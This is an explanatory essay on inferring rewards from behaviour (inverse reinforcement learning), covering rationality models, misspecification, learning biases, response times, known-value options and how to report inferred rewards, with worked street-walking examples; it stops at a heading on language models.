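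Chatbot developers routinely pool ratings from different judges. According to *PEBS* (2026), the usual procedure drops the judge's identity, so it confuses differences in how people use a rating scale with differences in the quality of the answers. The resulting scores fit an average judge who may not resemble any real one. The standard remedy, partial pooling, estimates each judge separately but pulls the estimates towards the group average, most strongly for judges who have given few ratings. This reduces the error from pooling but makes the judges look more alike than they are.

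Asking the same people twice is a simple check. In the town where half the walkers are indifferent, 73 per cent of people would give the same answer both times. If everyone had a gap of 1.05, only 62 per cent would. (People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so the second question should come well after the first.)

### Priors and short records

An observer with few observations usually adds a prior, a view of which rewards are likely before seeing any behaviour. Suppose the observer expects a gap near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees three left turns and one right turn. At β = 1, the best estimate is 1.10 without the prior, and the most probable gap is 0.51 with it. This shrinkage toward zero fades with more observations. After 300 left turns in 400 days, the estimate with the prior is 1.08.

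The shrinkage happens because the prior has its centre at zero. A prior centred on a gap of 3 would stretch the same estimate.

Short records cause the opposite error when the observer has no prior. If a walker turns left five times out of five, the best-fitting gap is infinite, yet a walker with a true gap of 1 does this 21 per cent of the time. The prior described above would give a gap of about 1.2 for this record, so here its pull towards zero helps on balance.

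### Agents that gave up on an option too early

So far the agents have known how much they value each option. Someone new to a town has to find out, and people who learn by trying options tend to end up too pessimistic about some of the ones they tried.

Denrell (2024) calls this the hot stove effect in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* and works through a simple case. Suppose a walker tries the right-hand street twice. The quality of the walk varies from day to day around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The walker takes the street ten more times if the first two walks are good on average, but only once more if they are bad.

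Someone whose first two walks average 1 takes ten more, which average 0 in expectation, so their expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. Someone whose first two walks average −1 takes only one more, so their expected final average is −2/3. The extra walks therefore offset a good start more than a bad one. Across all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of walkers end up with an average below zero.

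The bias grows in proportion to the variability of the experience. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected average is −0.705. People who learn this way will therefore avoid unpredictable options even if they don't mind risk, and an observer could easily mistake this for a preference for safety.

Some of the effect remains even for Bayesian learners, who give each experience exactly the weight it deserves. Their estimates are right on average, but Denrell proves that, with normally distributed experiences, most of them end up underestimating the option if they try it more after a good start. Those who start badly gather little further evidence and stay slightly pessimistic. Those who start well gather a lot, and some learn that the option is worse than it seemed while others discover that it is excellent. The average is still right because a minority hold very favourable beliefs, which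 offset the unfavourable beliefs of the majority.

A walker who remembers the right-hand street as −2/3 and the left as 0 will turn left on 66 per cent of days at β = 1. An observer who assumes that the walker knows both streets will undervalue the right-hand street, inferring that it is worth 0.67 less to the walker than the left when the two are equal. If the walker stops taking the right-hand street, years of further observation won't correct the error. If they keep taking it now and then, their belief will slowly improve, and so will the observer's estimate.

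*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a similar result for a wide class of learning rules. But Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, warn that this holds only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. Trying an option more after good results biases its average downwards. Stopping after a good result biases it upwards, and so does looking only at the option with the best results. For example, if someone repeats an action with a 50 per cent chance of success until it first succeeds, the success rate they record will be 69 per cent on average. An agent may therefore underestimate the options it abandoned and overestimate the one it has just settled on, and both errors make the observer's gap too large.

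An observer who watches the learning itself can do better. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study agents that follow a known rule for trying options with rewards between 0 and 1. Under one such rule, the agent tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls below the best average by

2 √(2 log T / t),

where T is the total number of tries it plans and t is how often it has tried each remaining option. With T = 10,000, dropping an option after 200 tries suggests a gap of about 0.61, and dropping it after 800 tries suggests 0.30. The moment of giving up therefore shows how much worse the option seemed.

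Guo and colleagues prove that no method's error can shrink faster than the square root of the number of tries grows, so an agent that explores four times as much allows estimates about twice as good. Counting how often the agent took each option isn't enough, even with unlimited data. If the agent explores at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best option, the timing contains no information about the gaps.

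How much the observer can infer depends heavily on what it knows about the learning rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the agent's average loss from imperfect choices goes to zero over time. The observer can then work out the best action by predicting that the agent will repeat its latest choice, but no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the gaps. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and its estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, the observer can recover the gaps from how often the agent chooses each action, given β and the average reward. This works because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record.

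### Impatience and overconfidence

No behaviour model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. An observer needs to know how much error a slightly wrong model causes, and in which direction.

Whether the inferred reward is too high or too low depends on the observer's mistake. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize 20 steps away. If their discount factor is 0.9, the prize must be worth 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that it is worth only about 1.2. Overestimating someone's patience therefore leads the observer to underestimate the rewards that person is willing to wait for.

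Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the observer overestimate the reward. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that they believe has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize. The prize is then worth 5 to them. If the true chance is 50 per cent and the observer assumes that the person knows this, the observer infers that the prize is worth 8.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated both mistakes on three small grids. An agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or carry on past lava to a goal worth more, and 30 per cent of its moves went astray. One version underestimated how often that happened and headed for the goal too readily. Another discounted future reward too steeply and stopped at the waypoint too readily. The observer assumed that the agent was Boltzmann-rational, with correct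 beliefs and discounting. Hong and colleagues measured only how large the error in the goal's inferred value was, but the set-up implies that the observer overvalued the goal in the first case and undervalued it in the second. In both cases, small mistakes in the observer's model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also tested ten people on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the observer has to infer where the pad is. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed the program with near-perfect play. The more closely the observer's model matched the players, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

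This is encouraging, though the test made the task easier in one way. The program that imitated the players also served as the standard of correct behaviour, so there was a perfect model to mix in, and nobody has such a model of a real person.

### Two theorems that point in opposite directions

Hong and colleagues prove one reassuring result and one alarming one. Let D be the average divergence between the true policy and the assumed one, which is zero when the two choose identically. If both models satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

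expected squared error in the reward ≤ 2D/c,

where the constant c is larger when the probability of the observed choices falls off more steeply on either side of the best-fitting reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Many simple biases seem to satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues also found an easy navigation problem that doesn't.

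Without the condition, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong when actions vary continuously, as in steering. The example that shows this is artificial. The true agent behaves almost exactly as assumed, except that, under one extreme reward, it is enormously more likely to take actions within a tiny distance of the ones the observer happened to see. The observed actions are then strong evidence for that reward, but the observer can't know this. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to depart from the model at exactly the actions someone observes, which seems fair.

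Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that the reassuring theorem assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it measures error by the distance between the numbers in the two reward functions. If the difference in reward between two options is 0.001 under one function and −0.001 under the other, the functions are very close by that measure, yet they rank the options in opposite orders. Their own measure, which depends only on how reward functions rank policies, places these two as far apart as possible.

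Skalse and Abate prove that, on their measure, no continuous behaviour model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee even a roughly correct reward when the observed policy is slightly off. Ties are a large part of the reason. If someone chooses the left street on 50.02 per cent of days and the observer records 49.98, the inferred preference reverses, but acting on a reversed preference of that size loses almost no reward. Hong and colleagues' measure can miss a reversed ranking, while Skalse and Abate's gives full weight to reversals that hardly matter, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

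Their result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose turning left brings a reward of 900 at once and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90 these cancel, and the walker is indifferent. An observer who knows the later penalty but assumes a factor of 0.91 infers an immediate reward of 910. Someone who uses that inferred reward to plan for the walker with the correct factor will favour the left by 10, which equals the whole reward for reaching the shop. Any mistake in the discount factor, however small, will produce an error like this if the rewards are large enough and nearly cancel. The same is true of small mistakes in the transition model. As with the late bus, ruling out enormous rewards gives some protection.

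### Which mistakes are safe

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate (2023), identifies exactly which wrong models still lead to a useful reward given unlimited data.

An observer who models an agent as Boltzmann-rational will rank all policies correctly if that is true of the agent, even if the observer assumes the wrong β. Any other mistake in the model can make the ranking wrong. A weaker guarantee, that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, covers many more agents. It holds as long as the agent takes every action at least some of the time and takes the best ones most often.

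When several actions tie for best, the weaker guarantee holds only if the agent takes them all equally often, so it doesn't cover the walker who turns left from habit.

The assumption of strict optimality is less robust. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no mistakes, even if the observer only wants the optimal policies. Neither assumption gives an exact guarantee if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition model.

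### Mistakes that make rewards easier to infer

An agent's mistake harms the observer's inference when the observer doesn't know about it, but can help when the observer does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, overconfidence and random error. The agents acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps at a time and knew exactly how the agent went wrong.

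For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, some degree of it led to better inference than perfect rationality. (The exception distorted the rewards themselves, weighting losses more heavily than gains.) A perfectly rational agent often behaves the same way under many different rewards, while an irrational agent's behaviour may vary with the reward.

A driving simulation shows why. A car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The observer started out believing that each was 25 per cent likely.

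| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Typical probability that the observer gave to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other cars under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about it.

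In the same experiments, an observer who wrongly treated an irrational agent as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10 sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their starting beliefs. In one case, a short-sighted agent walked to a small nearby reward because it hadn't noticed a larger one further off. The observer concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much larger, and so undervalued it.

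Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model was often enough. An observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, usually did better than one who assumed its errors were random. These results all come from simulated agents with one bias each, while real people have several at once.

### Fitting β to the person

Ghosal and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They kept the Boltzmann formula but estimated β by telling simulated people which reward to pursue and observing how reliably they pursued it. They then used this β to infer unknown rewards from five more responses, and compared this with assuming β was 1.

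When people were very unreliable, measuring β gave much better results, almost as good as knowing its true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. To see why, suppose someone picks an option worth 2 less than the best one. An observer who assumes a β of 1 thinks the true reward makes this choice at most 14 per cent as likely as the best one. An observer who assumes a β of 5 puts the figure at 0.005 per cent, and so almost rules out the true reward after a single mistake.

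This is compatible with the theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking intact, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and an observer who can make the rewards as small as necessary. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had five responses and a fixed list of 1,000 possible rewards. It could not shrink the rewards, so it became overconfident in a wrong reward. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is uncertain.

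They also tested people whose mistakes weren't random. Measuring β helped with short-sighted people and with those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, because the β that best described an optimist changed from one reward to another. When the short-sightedness or optimism was extreme, nearly all candidate rewards fitted equally badly or equally well, and no choice of β could identify the true one.

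A small study with seven people gave similar results. They steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Measuring β improved the rewards inferred from the steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

A single number can't represent a mistake that always goes the same way. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. People usually underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. But an observer whose model includes only random errors has no reason to prefer this explanation to the theory that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

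Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned, using tasks with known rewards, and then used it to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than making a wrong assumption about the people's bias, but the network's inaccuracies outweighed this improvement. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling planning, again using tasks with known rewards.

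### Causes, directions and checks

The table also includes errors from near-identical options, wide margins and judges.

| Cause | Direction of the error | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards fit equally well | None, until a convention or prior picks one | Refit with a different convention and compare the forecasts |
| A wide-margin method meets a hidden tie | Undervalues the option that the agent never takes | Put a small price on the usual option |
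| Assumed β too high | Shrinkage; overconfidence if the scale of the rewards is fixed | Measure β on clear choices with known rewards |
| Assumed β too low | Stretching | The same |
| β varies between pairs | Either way; can reverse the ranking | See whether the log-odds add up across three options |
| k near-identical options counted separately | Undervalues each copy by (ln k)/β | Remove some of the copies |
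| Pooling different people | Usually shrinkage; can undervalue what a minority strongly wants | Ask the same people twice |
| Prior centred on zero | Shrinkage, which fades with more data | Widen the prior and refit |
| Short, unanimous record without a prior | Stretching, without limit | Collect more choices |
| Agent dropped an option after bad luck | Undervalues that option | Offer a free trial or better information |
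| Agent less patient than assumed | Undervalues later rewards | Vary the delay |
| Agent overconfident about a gamble | Overvalues the prize | Tell the agent the true odds |
| Judge goes by regret, observer assumes partial return | Undervalues actions with worse consequences | Compare segments that end in the same state |
| Judge can't see part of the behaviour | Shrinks differences that the judge can't see | Show the judge what was hidden |

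## Breaking ties with new data and acting on what remains unknown

Several of these checks need a new kind of data, because more of the old kind only reduces sampling noise. An observer can change the environment in which the agent chooses, measure how long each choice takes, or add an option whose value they already know.

### Changing the environment

The walker who turns left every morning may have no preference between the streets, or may get some extra reward b for turning left. Suppose the council blocks the far end of the left-hand street, so that this route now takes two streets instead of one. Each street costs 1, the shop is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, so the left route returns

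b − 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = b + 6.2,

compared with 8 for the right. An optimal walker who still turns left must have a b of at least 1.8. If the detour grows to three streets, the left route returns b + 4.58, and only a b of at least 3.42 would justify it. A walker who accepts the first detour and refuses the second therefore has a b between 1.8 and 3.42.

Closing the left-hand street altogether works differently. While it is closed, the walker has to turn right, which reveals nothing about b. The evidence comes when the street reopens. Someone who goes straight back probably likes the left-hand street, while someone who keeps turning right was probably following a habit and has now picked up another. (They may also have found that the right-hand street is nicer than they remembered.)

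Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze. An agent always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Or perhaps square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path allows it. Moving the walls can separate these explanations. In one maze, the agent heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If it stays where it arrives and collects the reward at every step, this choice implies that γ⁴y ≥ γ¹¹x, where γ is the discount factor, so y is worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x. If γ is 0.8, y is worth at least 21 per cent as much as x.

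An observer who could build any environment would need few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure, for rewards that depend only on the state, starts with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent, in either state of a pair, stay there or move to the other. The state the agent chooses is at least as rewarding as the other. One environment can test every pair at once, so each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A tie does no harm, because the chosen state is as rewarding as the one eliminated. A second tournament finds the worst state.

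The observer then offers a gamble in each remaining state s. The agent can stay in s for good, or move permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it takes the gamble, then

α R(worst) + (1 − α) R(best) ≥ R(s).

The observer raises α for states where the agent gambled and lowers it for states where the agent stayed. Each round halves the uncertainty about every state's reward. With 1,000 states, each tournament takes 10 environments. After the tournaments, 7 more environments are enough to estimate every reward to within 1 per cent of the range from worst to best.

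Most of these environments are impossible to build in practice, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an observer with a limited menu. For each environment, the observer works out how much of the feasible set each possible behaviour would rule out, then picks the environment where the smallest of these amounts is largest. If V is the volume of all the rewards under consideration, n ln(V/ε) environments chosen this way rule out as much as the best strategy could guarantee with n environments, to within ε. For example, the greedy rule needs about 23 environments to come within 1 per cent of V of what the best strategy could guarantee with 5. Calculating the greedy choice exactly is impractical, so Amin and Singh approximate it by sampling rewards and environments.

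They tested the idea on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was typically off by more than 5, even with the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

The main weakness of the procedure is that it assumes the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. Each observation permanently removes rewards from the feasible set, so one wrong turn in an unfamiliar maze can remove the true reward. Letting the agent practise first would be wise.

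### Two environments or two discount factors

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove this by applying the earlier formula for the reward to each environment. For the second, with a tilde on everything that may have changed, it reads

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π̃(a|s) + Ṽ(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[Ṽ(s′) | s, a].

Subtracting this from the formula for the first environment removes the reward:

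(1/β) log [π(a|s) / π̃(a|s)] = (Ṽ(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[Ṽ(s′) | s, a]) − (V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a]).

The observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting. The right-hand side is linear in the unknown values, so n states and k actions give nk equations for 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to V and a matching constant to Ṽ always leaves the equations true. If the environments differ enough to determine one of the two value functions up to a constant, the observer also knows the reward up to a constant.

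For example, suppose someone lives in one of two towns and decides each month whether to stay or move. Staying in the first town earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns 0. The observer knows that β is 1 and watches the person make these decisions with two different discount factors.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays when in the first town | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Stays when in the second town | 33.5% | 41.4% |

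Let ρ be the unknown reward for staying in the first town minus the reward for staying in the second. Let L be the logarithm of the upper percentage divided by the lower one, and q the log-odds of staying in the first town. Staying leads back to the same town, so the difference in value between the towns is (ρ − L)/(1 − γ). This difference affects q after multiplication by γ, which makes it 9(ρ − L) for the first discount factor and ρ − L̃ for the second. The immediate rewards cancel when we subtract one log-odds from the other, so

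q − q̃ = 9(ρ − L) − (ρ − L̃).

Solving for ρ gives

ρ = (q − q̃ + 9L − L̃)/8 = (1.69 − 1.35 + 9 × 0.924 − 0.651)/8 = 1,

which is correct. The other differences in reward then follow from the log-odds.

Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can have large effects if the two environments are too similar. If the observer records 35 per cent instead of 33.5 in the first column, the estimate of ρ falls only to 0.95. If the second discount factor had been 0.89 instead of 0.5, the same error would have reduced it to 0.57.

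An experimenter can't make someone less patient on demand, but can get the same effect by adding a known chance that the game ends after each round. A 44 per cent chance lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.5. Comparing a patient person with an impatient one also works, provided they want the same things.

A second environment doesn't always remove all the ambiguity. The diversion on the left-hand street would distinguish the neighbour's rewards A and B, but it would still leave two numbers undetermined. There are four rewards on the way to the shop, and the neighbour has no choices to make once on either street, so we observe only two frequencies, one with the diversion and one without.

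A deadline can replace a second environment. In the last month, the person in the two towns has no future moves to consider, so their choice depends only on immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that if the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth, behaviour at different distances from the deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. For the two towns, a two-month task is long enough. The observer has to watch the person repeat the task many times, because each run contains only one decision at each distance from the deadline.

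### Timing the choice

If the walker is Boltzmann-rational, a hundred left turns in a row show that they prefer the left-hand street, but show little about how strongly they prefer it. The time they take to decide might show more. Psychologists often describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which a marker starts halfway between two finishing lines, one for each option. The marker drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, while random jolts push it back and forth. The person chooses the option whose line the marker reaches first.

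If each line is a distance a from the start and the gap in reward is g, then, as Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, set out,

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ag)) and average time = a tanh(ag) / g,

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The choice formula is the usual logistic curve with β = 2a. When the options tie, the average time is a², the longest possible for that a. The table gives the values for a = 1.

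| True gap | Chooses the better option | Average decision time | Gap inferred if the observer overlooks a delay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 1.43 |

As the gap grows from 2 to 5, the choices hardly change but the average time falls by more than half. If we score choosing one option as 1 and the other as −1, the gap equals the average score divided by the average time.

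Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the error in estimating them from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The error grows much more slowly when response times are also used. Their experiments support this result, but all the response times are simulated. Even in a test with real images, a scoring program supplied the rewards, and the drift-diffusion formula generated the choices and response times.

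The last column of the table shows why real times are harder to use. They include the time people need to look at the options and press a button, which has nothing to do with preference. An observer who counts this as decision time underestimates every gap, especially when the preference is strong. Sawarni and colleagues treat the delay as known in their main analysis and design their method so that small errors in the delay have little effect. They note that when people compare texts, the delay may depend on the texts. Preferences between long answers could then look weaker than equally strong preferences between short ones.

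Carelessness can also make a judge choose quickly. In the earlier example of uneven attention, a judge studied one pair with a β of 2 and glanced at another with a β of 0.2, although both gaps were 1. In the drift-diffusion model, those values correspond to an a of 1 and 0.1. The average score divided by the average time is g/a, which is 1 for the first pair and 10 for the second. An observer who assumed that a was the same for both would think the careless judgement reflected a preference ten times as strong. The observer can avoid this mistake by combining this ratio with the log-odds of the choice, which are 2ag. Multiplying the two and halving the result gives g², which is 1 for both pairs. But the calculation works only if the jolts are equally strong in both pairs and the figure for the delay is accurate.

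The results with real people are mixed. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) studied people choosing between earlier and later rewards. It fitted the drift-diffusion model to 100 choices from each person and predicted 40 more, with an average error rate of 6 per cent. Including response times improved the predictions and raised the estimated discount factors, so these people had looked less patient when the estimates used choices alone.

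In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained programs to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. Adding response times raised one program's accuracy from 78 to 89 per cent and another's from 69 to 88 on simulated people unlike those in the training data, but lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points on simulated people like those in the training data. They also used records of 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from people left out of the training, accuracy rose from 63 to about 70 per cent.

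Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to new people from choices alone is impossible, even with unlimited examples. Their proof covers a simplified program that can only apply one fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. The proof doesn't show that the choices lack the necessary information, since unlimited choices by a Boltzmann-rational person reveal the differences in reward between options when β is known.

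Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make weaker assumptions about timing. They compare times only within the same person's answers, so a slow reader doesn't look indifferent, and they use only the order of the times. The reward model learns to give larger reward gaps to comparisons the person answered faster. With simulated times, the method matched the standard one with 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

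Inferring the strength of preferences from response times didn't work with real times from MultiPref, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this was because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which added time unrelated to the strength of the preference. Ranking the comparisons by how much four workers agreed worked better, raising the score on a separate benchmark by 3 points. Asking workers whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. For a developer with a fixed budget, asking several people the same question currently looks like a safer use of money than timing their answers.

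Response times also can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The time a neighbour takes at the gate depends on the total value of each route, which is the same under rewards A and B. And someone who turns left from habit decides instantly, so the drift-diffusion model would wrongly attribute a strong preference to them.

### Adding options of known value

An option of known value can show how much the others are worth, as well as which is better. Suppose some action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state. The formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent's reward then becomes

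V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − (1/β) log π(a₀|s).

This gives one equation for each unknown value. The equations have a single solution when γ is below 1, so they determine the whole reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises this. Knowing the average reward of some reference policy in each state is enough, and those averages might come from a separate sample with recorded rewards.

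The observer must know the option's actual value, not set it by convention. Suppose the observer knows that ending the trip at a library on the left-hand street is worth 9 to the neighbour. Under reward A, walking on earns 10, so at β = 1 the neighbour walks on 73 per cent of the time. Under reward B, walking on earns 5, so they do so only 2 per cent of the time. A few trips would show which reward is right. A cash payment is the obvious way to create a known value, but a pound can be worth more to someone in some states than in others.

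The option also has to be competitive with the trips. If the neighbour could stay at home for a reward of zero, they would do so about once in 11,000 days, or 30 years, because the trips earn 8 and 9. They would choose an alternative worth 7 on 9 per cent of days.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use two pass marks for chatbot answers. Their model gives each answer an average reward r and a spread s, which reflects how much people disagree about the answer. Comparisons can't determine either on an absolute scale, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the choice probabilities the same.

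Now suppose that judges also say whether each answer passes a low bar, τ₁, and a high bar, τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that match the two pass rates. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With bars at 0 and 1, an answer that 69 per cent of judges pass at the low bar and 31 per cent at the high bar has an r of 0.5 and an s of about 1. An answer with pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent also has an r of 0.5, but an s of about 2. People comparing the two answers would split evenly, but opinions vary much more about the second.

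In the experiments, the pass marks came from other reward models and language-model judges, not from people. For models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72 per cent to between 78 and 82. On a second benchmark, two of the versions did slightly worse than the standard method. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from the stronger judges and not from fixing the scale. Human judges would also have to keep their pass marks consistent from one day to the next.

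### Using only what the feasible rewards agree on

Some questions have the same answer under every feasible reward. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, *Efficient Inference* shows that the observer can use log π(a|s) as a stand-in for the reward when comparing policies. The neighbour turns left on 27 per cent of days and right on 73, which gives stand-in rewards of −1.31 and −0.31. These differ by 1, exactly as the true returns of 8 and 9 do, so the observer can find the difference without deciding between rewards A and B.

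The same method can predict behaviour after the council removes an option. If there were a third street and the council closed the left-hand one, every feasible reward would predict the same split between the other two. The paper also shows how to calculate confidence intervals for such results, which flexible methods for inferring rewards generally lack.

This approach gives no information about diversions, changed discount factors or anything else for which the feasible rewards imply different answers. Its estimates can also be unstable for rare actions. The log-probability of an option is −6.9 if the agent takes it once in 1,000 days and −6.2 if the agent takes it twice, so a single day can change the option's estimated value by 0.7.

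### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Observing people who choose badly can narrow the feasible set, as long as the observer knows roughly how badly they choose. If an optimal walker always turns left, the observer learns only that the left-hand street is at least as good as the right. Suppose a second walker with the same wants always turns right, and the observer knows that this walker loses at most 0.5 in total reward by doing so. The total reward for turning left must then exceed the total reward for turning right by between 0 and 0.5.

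*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to any number of imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the observer states an upper bound ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The feasible set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their bound, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges it.

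Kim and colleagues prove that the set of candidate rewards can shrink almost entirely to those that make the truly best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. The demonstrators must vary enough to rule out each wrong reward, and the bounds on how far each one falls short of optimal must be close to the actual shortfall. In examples the researchers constructed, two standard methods kept a fixed error, while the error of their own method could be made arbitrarily small.

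This method depends on well-chosen bounds. If the second walker loses 2 by turning right, a stated bound of 0.5 excludes the true reward and limits the inferred gap to at most a quarter of its true size. A bound of 10 would be safe but nearly useless. It is also hard to say how much someone loses before knowing what they want. Exam results or success rates may help where everyone agrees on the goal. Even the best bounds cannot rule out a constant reward.

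### Choosing an action when the rewards disagree

Suppose a robot has to run the neighbour's errand during the diversion. It knows the feasible rewards but not which is true. For simplicity, suppose they differ only in φ, the potential of the left-hand street. Turning left returns 8 − 0.9φ and turning right returns 9. The robot's designer thinks φ is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 1.

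| Rule | Turn left | Turn right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 9.8 | 9 | Left |
| Highest return under the worst feasible reward | 7.1 | 9 | Right |
| Lowest regret under the worst feasible reward | 1.9 | 3.5 | Left |

Averaging is easy because a policy's return is linear in the reward. The policy's average return over the feasible set equals its return under the average reward, so the robot can plan once with that reward. Kim and colleagues credit Lazzati and Metelli with exact formulas for such averages, which they call reward centroids.

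The drawback is that the average depends on the range and weights the designer chose. If φ could lie anywhere from −5 to 5, its average would be 0 and the robot would turn right. The behaviour gives no reason to prefer either range.

An average reward is also a poor basis for forecasting, so a forecaster should instead average the predictions from each possible reward. If φ is equally likely to be −5 or 5, the neighbour will turn left during the diversion on either 97 per cent of days or 0.4 per cent, so the best forecast is their average, about 49 per cent. Predicting from the average reward gives 27 per cent.

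Planning for the worst feasible reward doesn't require any weights, but it does require limits on φ. Without them, turning left would have no worst case, because its return could be arbitrarily low. The worst return is also a dubious guide because adding a potential to the neighbour's home changes every return from there by the same amount. A reward can therefore look like the worst only because its numbers are low. Regret avoids this problem by comparing policies under the same reward.

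Minimising the worst regret can still lead to a poor choice, because it gives an improbable reward as much influence as a likely one. That may be reasonable if a mistake could injure someone, but it seems excessive for a trip to the shop. When the rules lead to different choices, as they do here, postponing the decision and watching the neighbour for a few days during the diversion is often better.

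### What to report

Anyone who publishes an inferred reward should report enough for readers to tell which of these problems could affect it. The right-hand column shows what an observer might write after watching the neighbour for 400 days.

| State | For the neighbour |
|---|---|
| The behaviour model, and whether β and γ are measured or assumed | Boltzmann-rational; β = 1 and γ = 0.9, both assumed |
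| What the agent believes | Knows that both streets are open |
| Which options count as separate | Two: left and right |
| Where the behaviour took place | Ordinary days only |
| What every feasible reward agrees on | Turning right returns 1.0 more than turning left, give or take 0.2 |
| What stays free, and how the observer chose | Three potentials; assumed that reaching the shop earns 10 by either street |
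| A forecast that depends on that choice | Left turns during a diversion: 27% under reward A, 97% under reward B |
| The likely direction of error | The gap is too large if the true β is above 1, and too small if it is below |
| What would settle the matter | A week of choices during a diversion, to separate A from B |

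## Inferring what a language model is pursuing

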